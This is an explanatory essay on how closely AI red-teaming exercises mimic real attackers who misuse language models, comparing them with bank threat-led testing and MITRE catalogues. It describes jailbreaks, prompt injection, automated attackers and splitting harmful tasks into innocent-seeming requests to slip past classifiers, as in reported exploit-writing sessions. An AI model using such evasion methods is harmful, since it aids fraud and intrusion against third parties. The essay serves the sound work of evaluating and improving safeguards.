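# How faithfully AI red teams emulate the attackers who misuse models

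## What AI red teams do and what faithful emulation would mean

An AI red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks an AI system with permission to find its weaknesses. Companies that build large language models use red teams before and after release to learn about misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause harm or break the law. Fraud, computer intrusion and propaganda are common examples. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and then to Cold War simulations in which an American "red team" played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the idea in the 1980s, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

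In those older settings, the red team played an opponent with its own aims and means. In AI, the term is used more loosely. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, counted eight mentions of red teaming in a 2023 US presidential order, which defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. That definition calls for adversarial methods but doesn't specify an adversary. Whether a test resembles what people who misuse models actually do is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends first on how those people reach a model and what they encounter there.

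### How users reach a model and what stands in the way

Most people use a model through a chat application such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, where the developer begins every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Programmers can send requests to the same model from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and they write the system prompt themselves or leave it out. People can also use a model through coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are agent frameworks, software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps with little human direction. In a coding agent, the model can edit files and run commands, while a chatbot would only describe the steps.

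Protection also varies with the customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Open-weight models are the least protected, because anyone can download their parameters and run them outside the developer's control. The British government's AI Security Institute points out that once the parameters are public, most safeguards outside the model become largely infeasible, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

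Safeguards, the measures that hinder misuse, come in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before GPT-6 Astra's release, lists trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and the disruption of threats. A trained refusal is the model's learned tendency to decline a harmful request. Classifiers are separate automated systems that screen traffic and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two stages of screening for computer attacks. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, an older model answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company deliberately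 sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, which means honest users get some needless refusals. A jailbreak is an input written to get harmful help despite these safeguards.

Monitoring and bans work more slowly. Developers search past traffic for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk. Unlike a refusal, which concerns one request, monitoring follows an account over time, so a test made of isolated prompts does not test it.

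### Who does the testing

Four kinds of red team test these defences. A developer's internal staff have the widest access, including versions of the model without safeguards and automated attackers built for the purpose. Paid contractors usually work through the API for the length of an engagement and, as Feffer and colleagues found for expert testers, sometimes also receive a version without guardrails. Participants in public competitions and bounty programmes generally use the same chat window or API as customers, often with a time limit. Government institutes test models before release, and Anthropic has promised US government testers early access to both models and safeguards, with its own engineers to work beside them. The UK's AI Security Institute examines safeguards as well as capabilities, as it explains in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Crowd workers, whom developers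 hire through data-work platforms, don't fit neatly into one group because they are paid as contractors but tend to have the same limited access as the public.

Developers mostly describe red teaming by its volume. Quartz (2026) reported that before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, government and third-party testers had spent thousands of hours on the new models without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. SC Media reported about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty on Fable 5. These counts measure effort but don't show whom, if anyone, the testers were imitating.

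### Three aims under one name

The loosest aim of red teaming is to find any flaw. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the usual picture, in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then try one strategy after another to make it do so. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from an industry body of AI developers, is similarly broad, covering any structured probing for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Because any unwanted output counts, regardless of who might want it, testers who are short of time look for flaws that are easy to find. Feffer and colleagues found that some of them kept returning to the same risk area because it gave quick results, and warned that harms which take more work to elicit may go completely untested.

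Worst-case testing is more demanding. Testers assume a hypothetical attacker, as strong as they can make it, and look for the most damaging thing it could do with the model, whether or not anyone has done it. Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out cyberattacks with all safeguards off, because its risk assessment depends on what the underlying model can do. The search for universal jailbreaks is also a worst-case test.

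In adversary emulation, a tester copies the documented behaviour of a particular threat actor (a person or group that carries out or attempts attacks) or type of threat actor. The tester works from threat intelligence, which is evidence about actual attackers, their aims and their methods. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call adversary emulation the defining feature of red teaming and say that AI red teams often neglect it. They say these teams concentrate on the model in isolation, speculate about threats without checking them against threat intelligence, and overlook easier ways to achieve the same end. For example, a tester may work hard on a jailbreak to get material that a web search would find.

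Only adversary emulation is meant to resemble real attackers, and opinions differ on whether all AI red teams should adopt it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software and that cybersecurity routines would stifle a rapidly changing field. Majumdar and colleagues would instead widen red teaming to cover the assumptions and organisations behind a system. Yet they too note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so a worst-case test may not show how a typical attacker behaves. The purpose of published exercises is often vague, so readers can't reliably infer the testers' aim from the label "red teaming" alone.

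### Six dimensions of faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a test matches a given attacker on six dimensions: the goal, the wording of the request, the method, the resources, the access route, and persistence after a block. Some of these dimensions already appear in the literature. Feffer and colleagues' questions for planners of red-team exercises include whether testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary", and CSET advises planners to check whether a testing tool reaches the system the way relevant threat actors would.

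A hypothetical small rental fraud illustrates all six. Three people advertise flats they do not own, collect deposits from would-be tenants and disappear. They use a chatbot for the writing. A developer testing for this harm might send the model a single prompt that openly asks for a message to trick a tenant into paying a deposit on a nonexistent flat, then record whether the model refuses.

| Dimension | One-prompt test | The rental fraudsters |
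|---|---|---|
| Goal | A text that a judge marks as help with fraud | Deposits from many tenants over several weeks |
| Wording of the request | Names the crime | Reads like a letting agent's, with a cover story (a false reason that makes the request look legitimate) or no reason at all |
| Method | One request | Decomposition: separate requests for an advert, a reply and a translation, each harmless on its face |
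| Resources | One line from a prompt set and an engineer to run it | Three people, a few accounts, little technical skill, long experience of what tenants believe |
| Access route | API without a system prompt | Chat application on a phone |
| Persistence after a block | None; a refusal ends the test | Rewording, a new account, another model, or writing the message by hand |

A model could pass this test every time without hindering fraudsters, mostly because their wording and methods give it little reason to refuse. Anthropic reports that contractors at Trajectory Labs found the same effect with computer attacks when they tested Fable 5.1. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, so in ten sessions the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage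 of a software flaw), though only with the help of a second, weaker model. Some tests do take their wording from real users. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor partly on difficult requests drawn from actual use.

The access route alone can change results substantially. On single harmful requests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 99.53% of the time with the Claude.ai system prompt. The failure rate was therefore roughly eleven times higher without the prompt (5.33% against 0.47%). Neither setting included the live product's real-time probes and offline monitoring. A tester who used the bare API to study fraudsters in the chat application would overstate the model's failures, and one who used the Claude.ai system prompt to study attackers on the bare API would miss most of them.

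A red team can have more resources than the attackers it emulates, or fewer. An internal tester with an unprotected copy of the model has more than almost any criminal. But Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found engagements as short as thirty minutes and none longer than two weeks, whereas a gang may have months. Skill matters as much as time. The fraudsters know which messages tenants answer, and a security engineer probably does not.

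Attackers who keep trying can succeed even when each attempt is likely to fail. If each request has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, somebody who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from a block, which raises their chances, and repeated blocks may attract the monitoring team, which lowers them. One of Anthropic's automated attackers emulates this persistence more closely than a one-prompt test does. It may call the protected model up to 400 times, is notified of each block and can return to an earlier point to try something else. But a test of one model still leaves out the fraudsters' options of switching to a competitor's model or working without one.

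### What an unfaithful test can support

A test that doesn't closely emulate real attackers may still be the right one to run, because a successful attack establishes a weakness whoever carried it out. CSET compares red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault. If they get in, the vault has a problem. Simple prompts, repeated on each new model, also show where it has become worse, without testers having to imitate real attackers. Through the API, Fable 5.1 did almost two percentage points worse on single harmful requests than the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the gap to illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then supply related practical detail.

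Unlike emulation, worst-case tests also don't depend on attacks that somebody has already made and somebody else has noticed. They can provide some reassurance too, because if a team stronger than any likely attacker fails, weaker attackers using the same method will probably fail as well. But those attackers may use a different method. In CSET's example, a bank that equips its red team with lockpicks learns little about whether a con artist could persuade an employee to open the vault. Similarly, failing to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing is no evidence that a model would stop the rental fraudsters, who need no jailbreak.

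Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a more exact way to state the limit. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that a judge counts as having obtained harmful help. They treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which has a definite meaning only relative to a threat model with three parts: criteria *s* for success, a distribution *D* of harmful requests, and conditions *C*, such as the attacker's resources and information. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, the probability is

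α = Pr[*s*(*R*; *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn from *D* under conditions *C*,

where *P* is a request and *R* the system's response. The attacker's goal and wording bear on *s* and *D*. Method, resources and access route belong to *C*, while persistence also requires a rule for combining repeated attempts. A test with a different *D* or *C* still estimates something, but it does not estimate the success rate of the attackers in question. A 2% rate on one-prompt tests therefore does not mean that fraudsters succeed 2% of the time, and two rates from different threat models do not show which of two models is safer. Nor does α give an incident rate, the number of harmful events per period or per unit of use. That depends also on how many people try and how often harmful help leads to actual harm.

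A successful test attack also doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from it. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave little uplift, meaning it let a person do little more than they could by other available means. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but measuring uplift requires such a comparison. The company has since proposed to score jailbreaks partly on how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack and how easily someone could obtain the technique.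 Both depend on what attackers know and can do, and the researchers who find a jailbreak may be far more skilled than the people who would use it.

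## How cybersecurity teams imitate known attackers, and how far AI red teams follow

Adversary emulation in computer security follows an established procedure. The most detailed public instructions come from financial regulators, who want to know how well a bank would withstand the groups most likely to attack it.

Three sets of rules govern these tests in Europe. British regulators have used the CBEST scheme since 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes its current form. Authorities in the EU can choose to adopt the TIBER-EU framework, which the European Central Bank (ECB) most recently revised in *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing", normally at least once every three years. The European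 Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out DORA's technical rules for these tests and follows TIBER-EU closely. Where the texts differ, DORA and its technical rules take precedence because, as the ECB notes, only they are legally binding.

### The steps of an emulation

An emulation begins with choosing an attacker. In a bank test, a specialist company, the threat intelligence provider, looks for what an attacker could find from outside the bank, such as leaked passwords, exposed software and revealing posts by staff. It also profiles the motives and usual methods of the groups likely to target that bank, and turns the profiles into fictional scenarios with real precedents. The Bank of England wants these scenarios to focus on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible". A DORA test needs at least three scenarios, and the ones the provider proposes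 must differ in their attackers and methods.

Next, the provider breaks the attacker's behaviour into techniques. A common reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and its techniques are the means, such as a deceptive email. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the part of the October 2026 edition on company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, with entries for 178 groups and 57 campaigns. An analyst can look up a group and give the testers a list of the techniques that investigators have tied to it. The Bank of England asks the companies involved to describe attacks with ATT&CK or a similar scheme so that everyone uses the same terms.

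The testers then write a plan that names the simulated attacker and its goal, the targets to reach (called flags), the expected route, and alternatives in case that route fails. Under CBEST, every test step must map back to a scenario in the intelligence report, a link the Bank of England calls the "golden thread". This link lets a reader check that the testers used a method because attackers use it, not just because the testers were good at it.

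Because the tests run on live systems that customers depend on, the parties first agree which methods are off limits, who can halt the test and how far the testers may go. CBEST testers, for example, may get to the point where they could destroy data, but go no further. Only a small control team within the bank knows about the test. The bank's defenders, called the blue team, are not told, because expecting an attack would make them more alert than usual and distort the result.

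Under DORA the attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers may improvise when something fails, as an attacker would, but they must obey the law and often have less time than a real group, which may prepare for months. If they get stuck, the bank can therefore give them a "leg-up", such as inside information or access to an internal network. Under TIBER-EU, each leg-up should be recorded so that readers can tell which steps the testers managed alone. An AI developer that gives testers a model without safeguards is giving them similar help, and should note this in its results.

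After the attack, the testers report what they did, and the blue team reports what it noticed, with supporting log entries. The two sides then replay the test step by step. The bank learns whether attackers could get in, whether its staff would have caught them, and how soon.

The last step is to fix the weaknesses and test again. For each finding, the bank must record the root cause, the planned repair, who is responsible for it and the risk of not fixing it. The bank does not pass or fail the test. Testers and defenders may retry some scenarios together immediately, but the next full test can be three years away. That would be far too slow for a language model. Anthropic's Fable, for example, went from version 5 to 5.2 within 2026.

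| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the intelligence | An independent, accredited company | Always an outside company |
| Who attacks | An independent, accredited company | Usually an outside company. DORA bars the largest banks from using their own staff, and other firms must hire outsiders at least every third test |
| Who oversees | The financial regulators, who lead the assessment | A public authority, whose test managers follow every stage |
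| Typical length | 9 to 12 months in all | About 4 to 6 weeks of intelligence work, 2 to 3 of planning, at least 12 of attack, then about 18 or more for reports and repairs |
| Main documents | Scope, targeting report, threat intelligence report, test plan, test findings, assessment of detection and response, remediation plan | Scope, threat intelligence report, test plan, separate red-team and blue-team reports, summary, remediation plan, signed attestation |

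A firm that designs its own test has an incentive to make it easy, so outsiders check the firm's choices at several points. The firm helps to set the scope and, under DORA, selects the scenarios, but the authority must approve the intelligence report and the test plan. CBEST testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left vulnerable systems out of the scope or tipped off its defenders. A TIBER-EU test manager can refuse to recognise a test because of such breaches.

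### What ATLAS adds for AI systems

ATT&CK mainly describes attacks on conventional computer systems. MITRE keeps a companion catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, says ATLAS covers machine-learning pipelines, language-model applications and agents. The catalogue includes methods such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read.

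ATLAS is much smaller than ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 edition, and its totals include no attacker groups. A team could look up a method or an incident, but not the habits of a named group. The same edition began to grade each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in research or an academic setting. These grades are useful for emulation, because a technique that has only worked in a laboratory doesn't belong in a copy of a known attacker, even if it would suit a worst-case test.

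Test plans built on ATLAS are even newer. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) described its first scenarios for emulating threats to AI systems, including prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The supporting code lets a team swap in different models, and MITRE plans to connect it to Caldera, its software for running emulations.

In the chatbot scenarios, the victim is the organisation that runs the AI system, whereas misuse usually involves a customer using the model to harm somebody else. ATLAS can help describe how that customer gets past the model's safeguards, and ATT&CK can describe a break-in that follows, but ATT&CK lacks entries for some behaviour that developers have found in banned accounts. A team that wants to emulate people who misuse models therefore has to build much of the attacker's profile itself.

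### Where AI red teams stop short

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of its older cybersecurity counterpart. They draw on an earlier systematic review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams, and compare which stages of an engagement each group of papers reports. None of the AI papers reported any of these four:

- pre-engagement, when the parties settle the scope, the threat model and the rules;
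- scanning, a survey of the target for ways in;
- vulnerability analysis, when testers work out which weaknesses are present and worth pursuing;
- cyber exploitation, a break-in through ordinary software.

Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, and no cyber paper did. The published AI work therefore mostly starts with the attack, midway through the procedure.

The review covers only what papers report, and red teams may have done more. A paper about a new jailbreak has little reason to describe a contract, and a company may define its scope carefully without publishing it. The list of stages also comes from cybersecurity, so the review faults AI papers for omitting work that may not apply to them. For example, someone testing a bare model through a text box has no network to scan. Omitting pre-engagement is harder to justify, because testers in both fields need to decide whom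 they are imitating.

Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams define a specific threat model and keep to it, build profiles of attackers from threat intelligence and system records, and update those profiles often. AI developers may be better placed than banks to build such profiles, because a developer that monitors its own service has records of people who have already tried to misuse it, while a bank's intelligence provider has to infer from outside who might attack.

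Other parts of the procedure transfer less easily to AI. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI developers often fail to protect researchers who test in good faith, which leaves outsiders without the agreed rules that bank testers have. Repairs are also harder, because many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, whereas programmers can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code. Researchers have studied inputs that fool image classifiers for more than a decade, with little progress in preventing them. The recommended response is to treat such a weakness as a class of related flaws, and to surround the model with other defences that make attacks harder. A retest should then try new variants of the attack, since these may still work after the exact prompt that a tester reported has been blocked.

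A weakness that one company has fixed may also appear in another company's models. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness.

CSET also puts the threat model at the centre of test design, but defines it more broadly than cybersecurity teams do. Its definition covers the AI system, the relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. In one of its examples, an attacker plants hidden instructions to make a company's AI assistant send out private data. In another, an ordinary user acts on false legal advice from a chatbot. The second risk is real but involves no attacker to emulate, so a developer can define a threat model carefully without doing adversary emulation.

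The choice of software can determine which attacker an AI red team imitates before the testers decide. In a bank test, an intelligence report would determine this instead. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that each tool's design implies its own threat model. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, runs a ready-made set of tests that centres on prompt injection. A fixed set is quick to run but may miss attacks that unfold over several messages. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives testers much more freedom, but they must supply their own data and code. Teams without programmers tend to be limited to the attacks the toolmaker had in mind.

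### A plan for a fraud group

A hypothetical rental-fraud gang, somewhat more capable than the three people described earlier, illustrates the difference. One of its six members can build a convincing website, and another handles the money. The gang uses a chatbot to write to prospective tenants and has run similar schemes for a year.

A developer that wanted to emulate this gang would first need rules that keep the public safe. Volunteers would play the tenants, the adverts would stay on a private test site, and no money would change hands. A few managers would know about the exercise, but the staff who monitor accounts for misuse would not, because they are the equivalent of a bank's blue team.

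| Stage | What the testers do | Does a model-only test include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the attacker | Build a profile of the gang from banned accounts and fraud reports | No |
| Open accounts | Sign up as ordinary customers, within the gang's likely budget | No, the developer provides access |
| Prepare the material | Ask for adverts and website text in the words a letting agent would use | Yes, though often as one blunt request |
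| Deal with tenants | Use the chatbot over several days to answer the volunteers' questions | Partly: it includes the model's replies but not whether they convince anyone |
| Collect the deposit | Stop when a volunteer agrees to pay | No |
| React to refusals and bans | Reword the request, open a new account or change to another model, as the profile suggests | Partly: it may include rewording |
| Compare with detection | Set the testers' log beside the monitoring staff's alerts and bans | No |

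A test of the model alone covers one of the seven stages fully and two others in part. It leaves out the points where account checks, monitoring and bans would apply. These safeguards may matter more than the model's refusals when a gang's individual requests look innocent.

An AI developer could not copy a bank test in full, even if it wanted to. Most of the systems an attacker passes through in a bank belong to the bank or its suppliers, and TIBER-EU has a procedure for including suppliers in the test. An AI developer controls only one step in the gang's operation. The site that carries the advert and the bank that receives the deposit have their own defences, which the developer has no right to probe without permission. The developer could, however, run a test without telling its own monitoring staff and later compare their alerts with the testers' log. This is probably the easiest part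 of the procedure to borrow, because it needs nobody else's consent.

### Known attackers or the worst imaginable one

The main objection to emulation is that it copies attackers' past methods, which they may have changed by the time a test begins. A CBEST assessment takes most of a year. The catalogues of techniques also change quickly. ATLAS had grown to 84 techniques by November 2025, 18 more than in September, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI.

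The objection is stronger for AI, because an unreleased model has no attackers yet. If it can do something its predecessors could not, people may attempt unprecedented crimes with it. The problem is most serious for rare and extreme harms. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone cause an epidemic cannot wait for a case to copy, so worst-case testing is the only one of the two methods it can use.

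Bank regulators have partly accepted the argument. The ECB tells testers to combine the techniques of several relevant attackers rather than simply replay old attacks. TIBER-EU and DORA also allow one scenario per test that does not come from threat intelligence, which TIBER-EU calls "scenario-X". Under the DORA rules, this scenario may rest on a "potentially fictive threat" if it helps anticipate what is to come. Each test needs at least three scenarios, so at least two must be based on threat intelligence. Sinha and colleagues similarly accept speculative threat models as a way to discover emerging techniques, but want the threat models as a whole to be comprehensive and grounded in reality.

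People who misused the last model are likely to try the next one with much the same goals, and familiar techniques can carry over to a new system. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. Its researchers mapped attacks on the agent to ATLAS techniques and identified a few "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. This is one case, and it concerns attacks on an AI system rather than misuse by its customers, but it suggests that a new system's lack of a track record hinders red teams less than it first seems to.

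The stronger reply is that worst-case tests cannot rank harms by how likely they are. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. The expected yearly damage from a weakness is roughly

*N* × *p* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of people who try to exploit it in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt leads to harm, and *h* is the average damage when it does.

Suppose testers find two weaknesses. Five people a year would try to exploit the first, one in ten would succeed, and each success would cost £1 million, so the expected damage is £500,000 a year. The second allows petty fraud. Each year 20,000 people would try it, a quarter would succeed, and each success would cost a victim £800, so the expected damage is £4 million. A worst-case test would rank the first weakness higher, although the fraud does eight times as much damage. The test gives a good idea of the largest possible *h* and,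 if the testers are stronger than any real attacker, a ceiling on *p*, but it provides no estimate of *N*.

But emulation doesn't provide *N*, the number of attackers, either. That has to come from threat intelligence gathered before the test. Emulation gives a more realistic *p* for one type of attacker. The reply therefore supports gathering intelligence more than it supports emulation, and it is unconvincing where there is no intelligence to gather. If nobody has yet attempted a catastrophic attack with a model, any figure for *N* is a guess, and a very large *h* may justify the test by itself.

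The right mix of evidence-based and worst-case tests depends on the harm. Banks suffer frequent attacks from groups that investigators have followed for years, so it makes sense for DORA to require that most scenarios come from evidence. Chatbot fraud is closer to that situation than biological misuse is. Developers already hold evidence about fraud, which they would ignore if they ran only worst-case tests. For biological misuse, they might have nothing to test if they insisted on known attackers.

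## What published red-team exercises test

No rule like DORA's requires AI developers to base their tests on evidence about attackers, so whoever writes a red team's instructions largely decides which harms and attackers the team considers. Some of these decisions appear in published instructions, contractors' accounts of their methods, and system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models.

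### How instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues' 2026 study of red-team instructions reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 using automated attackers. The researchers started from three earlier reviews, searched four scholarly databases and followed references until they found nothing new. They excluded fixed jailbreak texts, and attacks that work on a model's internals without prompts, because neither comes with instructions to analyse. Three of the researchers then read overlapping batches and grouped the differences in the instructions into thirteen dimensions.

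| Dimension | Range across the 228 |
|---|---|
| Risk named | Any harmful behaviour, up to one area such as medicine or cybersecurity |
| Length | A single line, up to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, up to complete worked attacks |
| Definition of harm | None, up to a list of categories with criteria for each |
| Testers' expertise | No requirement, up to licensed professionals and security specialists |
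| Target | A chat window on a text model, up to API access to a working agent |
| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to disregard ethical limits |
| Roles | Everyone writes prompts, or separate people prompt, judge and report |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score that steers the next attack |
| Form of results | Free text, or a fixed template |
| Limits on effort | Thirty minutes to two weeks, a set number of queries, or until results settle |
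| Timing | A live event, or separate tasks and unattended runs |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to help AI safety; for programs, a reward signal |

Anthropic's 2022 instructions were among the most open-ended, asking participants to "make the AI behave badly". Other organisations name one risk and divide it into subcategories. Two exercises that test the same system for the same class of harm may therefore give testers almost entirely different instructions.

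Instructions for human testers usually open with an objective, may suggest topics and strategies, and often list what testers must not do. Instructions for automated attackers tend to assign a role and a goal, and often add that no ethical constraints apply. In one typical example, the role is "expert red-teaming assistant", which is a tester rather than a fraudster or a spy. None of the thirteen dimensions on which instructions differ concerns which attacker the testers should imitate. Some exercises may have specified one, but instructions evidently did not often differ in this way.

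The review depends on what organisations choose to publish. Some release their full prompts, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. Organisers of live events may also have told participants things in person that they left out of the written report.

### One attacker, 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues tested whether wording changes the results by keeping the attacker the same and varying only its instructions. They started with five real texts written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model then revised each text to name one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the next named loss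 of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

Combining five texts, three harms and three levels gave 45 sets of instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, wrote 100 attack prompts for each set. Each prompt went to five open-weight target models, making 22,500 attacks. The prompts failed when sent as first written, so the researchers added PAIR, an established method in which the attacking model reads the target's reply and rewrites its prompt. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response out of ten and counted six or more as a success. Some responses were unusable, which left 20,812 for analysis.

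| Harm named in the instructions | Broad category | Subcategory | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The attack success rate was highest for the broadest instructions and lowest for those in the middle. It partly recovered at the narrowest level, entirely because of attacks for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more detailed. The drop was sharpest on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded target, where attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broad instruction and about 5% under either narrower one. The researchers think that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, while vaguer requests get through.

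A vague instruction probably also lets the attacker settle for an easier goal. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, this changes the distribution of harmful requests, so the two success rates estimate different things. A developer worried about poisons would learn little from a higher success rate if the extra successes involved milder harms.

The length of the instructions had the strongest statistical effect. Short instructions led to success in 18.0% of attacks and long ones in 19.2%, against 14.9% for those of medium length. After the analysis adjusted for differences between targets, harms and source texts, short instructions did better than long ones. The researchers suggest that short texts leave the attacking model free to use its existing knowledge and long ones supply material for a convincing pretext, while medium ones restrict the model without supplying enough material. Instructions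 with worked examples, which give the model something to copy, succeeded 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions with definitions of harm succeeded less often than those without (15.1% against 18.7%), possibly because a definition makes the model more cautious.

The findings on length, examples and definitions are weaker than those on the harm named, because the researchers did not assign these features at random. Some of the five source texts had examples and others did not, but the texts also differ in many other ways. With only five texts, the effect of including examples is hard to separate from that of, say, Gray Swan's style.

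Instructions also mattered less than one might think from the headline differences. By a standard measure of fit, their properties explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target model, the harm and the source text raised that to 10%. The kind of harm and the choice of target model had modest effects too. By the study's estimate, a typical change of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24 and a typical change of model by 1.31, which would raise a 15% success rate to about 18% or 19%.

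The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as a target. Success rates rose overall with the stronger attacker and fell with the stronger target. The experiment is good evidence that instructions affect a measured success rate. It can't show how much they affect human testers looking for fraud, because a program may follow instructions written for people more literally than people would, and none of the three kinds of harm tested was financial.

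### Coverage as a choice

Coverage is the share of attackers' goals, methods or circumstances that a set of tests includes. Feffer and colleagues call it "a design decision", because an exercise cannot show that a harm is absent if nobody was asked to look for it. If a developer's instructions name only violence and weapons, the developer learns almost nothing about rental fraud from a finding of few harms. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their instructions, or at least describe them on the thirteen dimensions. They consider a success rate uninterpretable without this information.

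Similar choices go into the prompt sets that many teams reuse. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build, evaluate or reuse such sets. Some wanted to study jailbreaks that people were already using, while others wanted to fill a technical or regulatory gap. The practitioners' academic backgrounds influenced whether they treated the work as open exploration or as sorting outputs into classes. Some wrote prompts from scratch, and others adapted existing sets or drew on people's conversations with models.

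Popular test sets define harm differently. AdvBench, a set of 500 short texts from 2023, treats a response as harmful if it breaks the model's own safety constraints, so misuse that the developer's rules don't cover would not count as a failure. HarmBench, from 2024, uses a standard list of categories such as violence and self-harm.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners' idea of risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. An adversary emulation would start from much the same circumstances. Interviews with 22 people cannot show how common the omission is across the field, but the review of 228 exercises points to the same omission. Judging how closely the prompts resemble attackers' requests requires a separate comparison with actual conversations.

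### A contractor's test for computer attacks

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes in some detail how Scale AI red-teams models for misuse in computer attacks. Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it has an interest in showing its methods.

The team starts with a written list of what it will test, covering eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance (finding out about a target) through exploitation to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Under the scoring rules, a grader rates the request before reading the response, because the same prompt looks innocent after a harmless answer and malicious after a dangerous one. The grader then rates how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For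 example, a user who receives an explanation must still write the code and find a target, while one who receives working code only has to find a target.

The two ratings together determine how serious a finding is. For example, if a model writes a working program that scans systems for weaknesses, the finding has medium severity when the user asked to check their own code, but is critical when the user named somebody else's system. The method also counts needless refusals as failures. This matters more in cybersecurity than in most areas, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers and, according to Oathout and colleagues, are most of the people who ask for it.

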